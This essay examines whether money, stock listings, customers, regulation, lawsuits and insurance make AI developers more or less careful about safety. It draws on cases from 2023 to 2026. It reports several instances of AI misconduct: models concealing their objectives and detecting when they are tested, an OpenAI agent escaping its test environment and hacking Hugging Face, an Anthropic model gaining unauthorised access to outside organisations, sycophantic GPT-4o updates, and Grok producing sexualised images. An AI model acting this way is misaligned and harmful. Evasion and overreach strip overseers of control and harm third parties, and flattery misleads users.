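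The directors contributed much to their own defeat by giving staff almost no explanation and not securing a lasting replacement for Altman, so the obvious reading, that money defeated a disinterested board, is incomplete. Staff may have threatened to leave out of loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse. Altman owned no shares directly. More than nine in ten employees signed the threat, so it is impossible to tell whether those with more shares were keener to sign.

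Accounts also differ on whether safety was at issue. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because directors who can't trust what they are told about safety can't supervise it, even if no particular model worries them.

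The episode is therefore stronger evidence about power than about motives. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and a rich partner was ready to employ them. A board that blocked a profitable model could face the same threat. It would be better placed if it could show staff alarming test results, which OpenAI's directors never did. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and their Class E shares give them a formal vote on some matters.

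### Whether conviction outweighs wealth

Many people at these companies have non-financial reasons for caution. Some went into the field because they feared AI, and they and their families would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). At the listing, he said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Great wealth could even make self-preservation a stronger motive, because another billion dollars changes little for someone who already has four billion.

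But self-preservation gives executives a reason to wait only if waiting makes them safer, which they may doubt when a rival is about to release a similar model. People who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may also hurry because they think the world is safer if it leads. They may be right, but acting on that belief also makes them rich, and even if they are sincere, we can't tell whether they believe it because of the evidence or because of the money.

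In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion that suits them while feeling impartial. Linda Babcock and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and then bargained over a settlement, with one student representing each side. When the students knew their side before reading, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it only after reading. Those who knew their side in advance also disagreed more about what a judge would award, even though they were paid for correct guesses.

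This suggests that people with no financial stake should read a model's test results before executives recommend a release. Someone who already hopes to launch when they first see the results may interpret them differently without noticing. A safety committee whose members own no shares could review the results, as long as it sees the raw data and not only management's summary.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues, 2014) examines the private home purchases of 400 finance managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities before the crash. If these managers had known that house prices were about to fall, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. Instead, some bought larger or second homes, and as a group they did no better than lawyers or other financial analysts. They apparently believed in the market they earned their living from, and having their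 own money at risk did not prevent the mistake. The study can't show that their pay caused this belief, since optimists may have chosen the job.

Some employees of AI developers have said that money affects safety. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special governance structures would not be enough to change this. A month earlier, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He then joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but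 he did not single out money as the cause.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 supports both sides of the argument. He put his convictions ahead of money when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. But OpenAI had been using departing employees' shares to keep them from criticising it, and others did sign. After the practice became public, the company dropped it and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

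Former employees who speak out are probably more critical than those who stay, so their statements can't show how common their view is. Still, their statements and the experiments together make it plausible that large shareholdings affect close decisions, such as whether an ambiguous test result justifies another month's work. They are much weaker evidence that insiders would release a model they believed likely to cause a catastrophe.

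### What a stock market listing changes

A listed company reports its results every quarter, and investors compare them with forecasts. If a model would add 10 per cent to Anthropic's monthly revenue, postponing its release from the last month of a quarter to the following month would lower that quarter's revenue by about 3 per cent. That could be enough to disappoint investors, even if the delay made little difference to the year's revenue.

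Executives of listed companies admit to responding to pressure over earnings. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value. Safety testing is vulnerable in the same way, because its cost is immediate and its benefit never appears in the accounts.

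Anthropic's founders have more freedom than most executives to disappoint investors. The prospectus warns that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which also makes the board harder to replace. But a low share price can still hurt the company by making new capital more expensive and shrinking the value of what staff own, so some may leave. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares at a discount simply because the company must balance their interests with its public purpose.

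A listing also makes it easier for early backers and employees to sell their shares, as Fortune noted when Anthropic first filed. Staff who have sold some can better afford to object or resign. But those who plan to sell soon have less reason to worry about later harm. Suppose a hurried release raises the share price by 3 per cent but has a 10 per cent chance, unknown to investors, of causing an accident two years later that would halve the price. Someone who sells after six months gains 3 per cent, while someone who keeps the shares loses about 2 per cent on average.

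Disclosure duties work in the other direction. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result." Buyers in a share offering can sue over a serious misstatement in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them, while later investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. A listed developer therefore takes a legal risk if it exaggerates how good its safety work is. The same rules encourage companies to publish broad warnings, which protect them in court, and to avoid precise promises they might break.

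Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting safety, whether or not the company is listed. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The standard is low, and directors who set up a reasonable system and pay attention to it usually win.

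Listing makes one more kind of lawsuit practical at a public benefit corporation. Shareholders in a Delaware company can sue if directors fail to balance profit with the company's public purpose, but in a private company the plaintiffs must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. A stake that size in Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion at the company's value on listing. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Such cases are still hard to win, because courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, and Delaware law doesn't treat owning shares as a conflict of interest in itself. People who are harmed by a model but own no shares can't bring this kind of case.

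## Customers and reputation as reasons for caution

Customers who own no shares in a developer can still punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Those who think safety is profitable argue that business customers want reliable models, that accidents drive away users and staff, and that training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful. If they are right, a developer that neglects safety loses money, and the fifth premise of the argument from commitments, that no opposing incentive is as strong, may be false.

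### The commercial value of alignment

Good evidence supports the claim about training. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a model's answers and trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run, so the method was worth a great deal of money. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

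But this training mainly teaches a model to satisfy whoever gives the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the trained model produced more toxic text than the original model when asked for it. A scammer also wants a model that follows instructions, and other customers have little reason to pay for one that refuses to help scammers.

Business customers care about errors. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 51 per cent of respondents whose organisations used AI said that it had caused at least one problem, and nearly a third reported problems from inaccurate answers. But when Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses in mid-2025, only 11 per cent had switched supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same developer.

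### When reputation makes a seller careful

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the economic logic in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller resists the temptation to cut quality if the future business it would lose is worth more than the money it would save. For an AI developer, the expected loss of business that a safeguard prevents is roughly

*Δp* × *t* × *s* × *V*,

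where *Δp* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *t* the chance that customers hear of the harm and trace it to the developer, *s* the share of business that would then leave, and *V* the value of all the developer's future business.

Suppose *V* is $1.5 trillion, and a $100 million safeguard lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point. These numbers are invented.

| | The model deletes clients' records | Criminals use the model for fraud |
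|---|---|---|
| Chance that customers trace the harm | 100% | 10% |
| Business that would then leave | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss prevented | $1.5bn | $15m |
| Buys the $100m safeguard? | Yes | No |

Harm must also be frequent enough for customers to learn from it. If one model gets 4 per cent of answers wrong and another 5 per cent, a business that checks 10,000 answers from each will easily see the difference. But if a careful developer runs a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster with each release and a careless one runs a 1 per cent chance, their chances of a clean record after ten releases are about 99 per cent and 90 per cent, so customers could hardly tell them apart before a disaster happened.

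Research on listed companies suggests that how much market value a company loses after misconduct depends heavily on whom it harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) found that British companies punished by financial regulators lost almost nine times as much in market value as they paid in penalties, but only when they had wronged their own customers or investors. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so their business partners apparently did not punish them for harming other people.

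### Who pays for a safer model

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product, and that company may take the blame when something goes wrong. Tsoy (2026) models this arrangement in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. A developer sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers' questions. The model saves each agency money, but its answers are occasionally insulting or contain bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine, while the developer suffers no direct loss.

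The companies act in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost of serving one customer is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs. The developer trains the model on *n* safety examples, and the agency adds *k* more. The developer's examples are less relevant to travel, so *ρ* is below 1. *β* sets how quickly accidents become rarer as training grows.

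Tsoy works backwards from the last step and finds that each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its competitors, and part of its gain is their loss. If *β* is 1 and there are five agencies, whose services score 0.5 on a scale from unrelated (0) to identical (1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53 per cent more safety training than would be best for the industry's profits.

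Adding competitors can still reduce safety. With five agencies instead of two, each aims for about 17 per cent less safety training, because it sells less and so has less to lose from accidents.

The developer gains from a safer model only through the fees it can charge. Suppose safety work costing $10 million would save each of five agencies $4 million, or $20 million in total. If the developer can bargain for only 40 per cent of that, its fees rise by $8 million, so it does not do the work. With ten agencies, its fees would rise by $16 million, so it would do the work. The five agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has decided.

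Developers usually charge businesses by the amount of text an AI model processes. In the economic model, this pricing weakens the incentive a little further, because a higher price per use also raises the agency's cost on every sale. In the example with five agencies, this pricing would cut the developer's share of the gain by about 14 per cent.

Extra safety work by the developer may not make the product safer, because agencies respond by cutting their own safety training. The total safety effort stays the same until they have no training left to cut. Having several developers to choose from lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, as long as switching between them is difficult.

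Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and races between developers, and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. It therefore covers the harms for which reputation should work best, but even for these the developer may spend too little.

### How investors and users have reacted

Investors can react strongly to an AI company's mistakes. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent on 8 February 2023, wiping out about $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard showed it making a factual error about a telescope. They fell by about 4.5 per cent on 26 February 2024, after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. But neither mistake endangered anyone. Investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind OpenAI, and a company can respond to that fear by hurrying or by taking more care.

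Users have also rewarded a developer for refusing some uses of its model. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude were 51 per cent higher on 28 February than the day before, and that people deleted ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate.

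The lasting effect is harder to measure. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market had already fallen from 80.9 to 52.9 per cent in the year to January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and business markets, and does not mention the Pentagon. The refusal also led the Trump administration to blacklist Claude.

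Anthropic's refusal was reported in the news, but users can't see whether a developer tested a model for three weeks or five. The episode therefore gives developers a commercial reason to turn down unpopular contracts in public, but hardly any reason to test their models for longer.

### The Grok image scandal

The best-documented test of reputation as a reason for caution involves xAI, whose chatbot Grok is part of Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the altered pictures publicly. A researcher counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images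 in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

xAI had done little to prevent this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

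The company was slow to respond to public anger. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Fortune that Musk had mocked people's concerns for almost two weeks. On 9 January, X took its first step, limiting image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that regulators were unimpressed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned that "If X cannot control Grok, we will", according to The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reports that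 xAI said the same day it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for paying users too.

The timing suggests that governments made xAI act, though public anger had helped prompt them. The new limits were narrow. Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still produced such images on request. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website in June. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows no finding against X by mid-October, and the EU's case was still open in December.

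#### What the scandal cost xAI

Users did not leave during the scandal. Reuters reports that Grok's share of the American market rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January. These figures seem to cover only Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, since their shares add up to 100 per cent. But Kantrowitz (2026), who counts more chatbots, also describes a surge in downloads just as the news broke. An analyst told Reuters that Grok's promotion on X was probably the main reason for the growth. In February, an xAI executive boasted to staff that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times as many as Google's image tool.

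Grok's downloads fell later, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today, which notes that limiting some functions to paying users apparently reduced interest. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok dropped from second to fifth place among chatbot apps worldwide by daily users over the same months, as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek overtook it. It seems more likely that some people had come for the free image tool and others found better chatbots than that users left in disgust, because disgust should have caused losses in January, when the scandal was at its height. The safeguard may therefore have driven away more users than the scandal did.

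Businesses and government agencies barely used Grok before or after the scandal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) counted more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier in American government records for 2025. Three involved Grok or xAI, and 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. Among the corporate users tracked by the security company Netskope, the share using Grok fell from a peak of 0.5% to 0.2%. One software executive blamed weak security, while a Pentagon source said that Grok was "just not the best model out there". GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon approved Grok for classified work even though officials at several agencies had warned about its safety.

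xAI therefore had few of the customers who would have cared most. A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals would probably have lost more, and would have had a stronger reason to prevent the scandal.

Investors were not deterred either. xAI announced on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, that it had raised $20 billion, though it had probably agreed most of the terms earlier. SpaceX bought the company in February at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what independent investors thought. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by then, but there is no evidence that they left because of the images.

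By August, SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable losses in all its litigation, including disputes over privacy and patents, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That is only about 0.4 per cent of what SpaceX raised in its listing. Losing access to whole countries could cost more. SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

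### When customers reward risk

In the Grok case, the product mostly hurt people who didn't use it. Customers can also prefer a product that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favour agreeable answers. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off.

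Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering ChatGPT update within days, but concern for reputation worked only because the flattery was obvious. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The market may not correct subtler flattery, because users may prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied 1,604 people who consulted AI about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trains on such ratings will make its model more flattering, even if no one there intends to.

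The same problem is stronger in companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, because the attachment that keeps customers paying can also harm those who are lonely or suicidal. Character.AI, a leading maker of these chatbots, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, after families had sued over teenagers' suicides.

Some customers want fewer refusals. xAI marketed "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes that had fewer safety filters. SpaceX later listed both modes as risks to its reputation, according to traeai's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Reducing refusals isn't always careless, because some refusals are mistaken, as when a model won't answer a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. But customers who are inconvenienced by refusals seldom hear about the crimes that other refusals prevent.

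### Which harms reputation covers

Reputation gives developers a strong reason to prevent frequent errors that paying customers recognise and dislike, such as wrong answers, broken code and leaked data. It is a much weaker reason to prevent fraud against strangers or flattery that users enjoy. Customers have no record for judging how well a developer prevents rare catastrophes, and after a catastrophe they might abandon careful developers along with the careless one.

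Large compute commitments give a developer more reason to avoid scandals that would drive away customers. If an accident cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, the company would lose about $565 million a month while its minimum compute payments stayed the same. A developer that can cut its costs when sales fall has less to fear. But large commitments give a developer no extra reason to prevent harm that its customers will never notice, and if safety work has to compete for money, the developer is likely to first fund the work that customers can see.

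## Regulation, lawsuits and insurance as reasons for caution

Customers rarely punish a developer for harm they never notice, but governments and courts can. A company that expects a fine or a damages bill has a financial reason not to harm strangers. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If *q* is the chance that the authorities detect a violation and punish it, and *F* is the penalty, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

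*q* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the rule. A $1 billion fine that a regulator imposes one time in ten deters no more than a certain fine of $100 million.

In the earlier example, a month's delay to a model that adds 10 per cent to Anthropic's revenue costs about $565 million. A company that skips a legally required test to save that month gains the same amount, so *q* × *F* must exceed that amount to deter it.

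### Three laws and their maximum penalties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

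California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can be fined under it yet.

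The table compares the maximum penalties with Anthropic's revenue of $5.65 billion a month. The EU bases its fines on the previous year's worldwide revenue. A fine in 2027 would therefore be based on revenue for 2026, which would be about $50 billion if Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $565m |
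|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly revenue or €15m, whichever is higher (about $1.5bn) | 8 days | 38% |
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |

It would take fines for 565 violations in California to cancel the gain from one month of haste. The state laws therefore work mostly through publicity and by requiring developers to keep their own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. Before SB 53, such a dispute would have been only about a voluntary promise. But a developer can make the law easier to obey by writing a less demanding framework.

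The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but it would burden some companies much more than others. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue would exceed €9 billion, because it would be based on advertising revenue as well as AI revenue. The fine would be a smaller burden for a company that is growing quickly. If Anthropic's monthly revenue doubled before it had to pay, the fine would equal four days of revenue instead of eight.

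#### How likely the EU is to impose a fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has few staff to judge the most dangerous models, and Christoph adds that even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. But the office started quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Mills's (2026) *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* reports that more than 30 companies received one. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* also allows fines for failing to answer properly, so a company that keeps quiet still risks a fine.

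The hardest case so far concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One difficulty may be that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, while at least the OpenAI agent was still in testing.

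By early December, the Commission had taken no visible steps beyond asking questions. A fine could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

The power to take a model off the market may deter more than any fine. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that revenue for three months would cost the company $3.4 billion, more than twice the maximum fine. But such an order would also cut off European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission would probably issue one only after something had gone badly wrong.

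### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies promised to set up controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, to hire an independent auditor to check the controls, and to have a board committee review the results. Some of the companies were already doing part of this (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

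Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories originally had no deadlines either. In early December they agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

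In the formula above, audits raise *q*, the chance that someone discovers a violation, but the accord leaves *F* at zero. The audits could still matter if a regulator asks for an auditor's report, or if a victim's lawyer uses it to show that executives knew about a danger and released the model anyway. That possibility gives a company a reason to fix the problems an auditor finds, but it also encourages the company to choose an auditor who is likely to find few.

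In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report that these auditors found 7 per cent of plants over the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The AI companies choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. Auditing a model is also harder than measuring pollution, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, as Bengio and colleagues report.

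Judging by Gan's model, the accord would not end the race, because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On the day Trump signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these promises with law, though none had passed by early December 2026. The table draws on Mills for the first bill and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) for the others.

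| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Senators Schatz and Warner) | A permanent AI Safety Board, and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Federal evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
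| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

A daily fine of $250,000 would come to $7.5 million after a month, or just under an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Requiring approval before release would be far more effective, because a company that skipped its tests could not sell the model. Carelessness would no longer gain it a month, so *G* would shrink. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four bills that deals directly with both external harm and racing, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto any of the bills.

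### What lawsuits have achieved

People can sue even when regulators are too busy to act, and damages can exceed any of these fines. The best-known cases over harm to users concern suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so no court decided who was responsible.

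In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to beat a Google launch. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, although bad publicity may have influenced that decision as much as the prospect of damages.

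Suits like Raine's can make rushing a release expensive, because a plaintiff who alleges negligence may obtain the company's emails and show a jury that executives overruled their own testers. But the sums have to be large to affect a release. OpenAI would have to lose about seven cases, at a hypothetical $50 million each, to match what it would lose by delaying a model that adds 10 per cent to its revenue by a month.

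The largest known payment by a frontier developer is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in September 2025 to settle a copyright case over its downloading of about half a million pirated books. The sum was so large because the authors could prove which books the company had copied, and because the law sets damages for each infringement, so nobody had to measure the harm. Victims of fraud or of a cyberattack usually have neither advantage. A penalty also weakens as a company grows. The settlement equaled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to it, and equals about eight days of revenue now.

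Courts have hardly begun to decide who pays when an agent acts on its own. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against computer intrusion and argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. A company that can't tell how much care a court will demand may take extra care to be safe, or may take less because it thinks it could lose even if it were careful.

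On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a different kind of suit in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, under California's law against unfair business practices. A court order could in principle prevent disasters that damages cannot deter, because it would not depend on tracing harm afterwards or on whether a company could pay for it. The suit will be hard to win. Private plaintiffs under that law must show they have already lost money or property, and few judges would want to halt an industry based on a forecast. The plaintiffs also cite executives' own warnings about AI, which could lead other executives to say less about the dangers.

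### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a company that has passed a loss to an insurer has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. But insurers want to avoid paying claims, so they may inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless or refuse to cover it. In a paper that was not funded by the AI insurance company he works for, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

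Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident for which it would owe $10 billion. A $30 million safeguard that halved that chance would reduce the developer's expected liability by $50 million.

| The developer's position | What it saves with the safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and can pay $10bn | $50m | Yes |
| Uninsured, and has only $2bn | $10m | No |
| Fully insured, at the same price whatever it does | $0 | No |
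| Fully insured, at a price that reflects the safeguard | $50m | Yes |

The developer with $2 billion is judgment-proof, so accurately priced insurance would make it more careful. But it won't buy such insurance voluntarily, because most of the cover would protect its victims. In this example, insurance would not make a rich developer any more careful, and badly priced insurance would make it less careful. An insurer can limit this effect by making the company pay the first part of any loss, but here that part would have to be at least $6 billion for the company to buy the safeguard.

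Insurers must also know which precautions work, but cyber insurers have sometimes made this harder to find out. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted more than sixty interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that the lawyers insurers bring in after a hack often tell investigators not to write down what went wrong, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. This protects the insurer from claims but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

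Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish developers for faulty products. Few companies would buy this insurance voluntarily, so Trout proposes making it a legal requirement. A specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few leading companies for the disasters that ordinary policies exclude. Each company would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on inspections. Trout would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because no independent party would check its conduct. Trout thinks a broad requirement to insure against everyday risks would be worse.

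#### What insurers will cover

The insurance market is far from this. EconoFact describes a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its lawsuits might require, and that some AI companies were considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic planned to pay part of its copyright settlement from its own funds, as Semafor also noted.

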